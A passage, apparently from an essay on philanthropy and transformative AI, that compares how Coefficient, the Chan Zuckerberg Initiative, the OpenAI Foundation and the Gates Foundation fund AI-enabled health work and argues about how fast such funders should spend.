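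The small budget is reasonable for this kind of research. If what Coefficient learns makes 1 billion dollars of later health grants 3% more effective, the gain will cover even the full 30 million. But the sum is too small for the trial networks and regulators that the scenarios call for. Grants under the call last up to two years by default, and the largest category is capped at 10 million dollars, so most of the money will fund plans and new organisations. If the plans are good, someone will soon have to pay for the slower, more expensive work.

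### Three foundations with much larger sums

The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropy of Meta's founder Mark Zuckerberg and his wife Priscilla Chan, has moved furthest towards AI-enabled science. *Biomedical philanthropy promises dramatic expansion and AI focus* (2025), a news article in *Science*, reports that the initiative is making science its core mission after ten years of also funding other causes. In November 2025 it said it would concentrate on Biohub, its network of biology institutes, and expand Biohub's computing to 10,000 AI chips by 2028. Its founders set out in 2016 to help cure, prevent or manage all disease by 2100, and now say AI could make this possible much sooner.

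Biohub has laboratories as well as chips, so it can produce the data its models need. This is a better plan than buying computing alone. But Biohub mostly works on basic biology, and a faster understanding of cells will help patients only after drug development and years of trials. A donor who agrees with the initiative about AI could do more by paying for those later stages than by copying it.

The OpenAI Foundation promised in October 2025 to spend 25 billion dollars on curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. It is giving faster than it did in 2025, but at 1 billion dollars a year it would take 25 years to spend the full amount. That pace would suit a funder that expects transformative AI to arrive late, which is odd for a foundation whose wealth comes from a company trying to build advanced AI as soon as it can. The foundation may need time to hire staff and find good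 projects. Its assets are mostly OpenAI shares, which makes it an awkward funder for independent scrutiny of OpenAI, so other donors should not assume that its resilience money will cover this work.

In May 2025 the Gates Foundation announced that it would spend about 200 billion dollars over 20 years, mostly on global health, and close at the end of 2045. Bill Gates said that too many urgent problems needed the money for him to hold on to it. In January 2026 the foundation and OpenAI also committed 50 million dollars in money, technology and support to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Africa by 2028, starting in Rwanda. This is a small experiment compared with the foundation's budget of several billion dollars a year.

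If the foundation spends evenly from 2026 to 2045, the working weights imply that almost 40% of the money will be spent after transformative AI has arrived. Some of that money will still be useful, because AI could take years to improve clinics in the poorest countries. But a funder that finds extra health delivery as cost-effective in 2027 as in 2042 should spend more early. The expected surge in giving from AI companies' employees is another reason to spend early.
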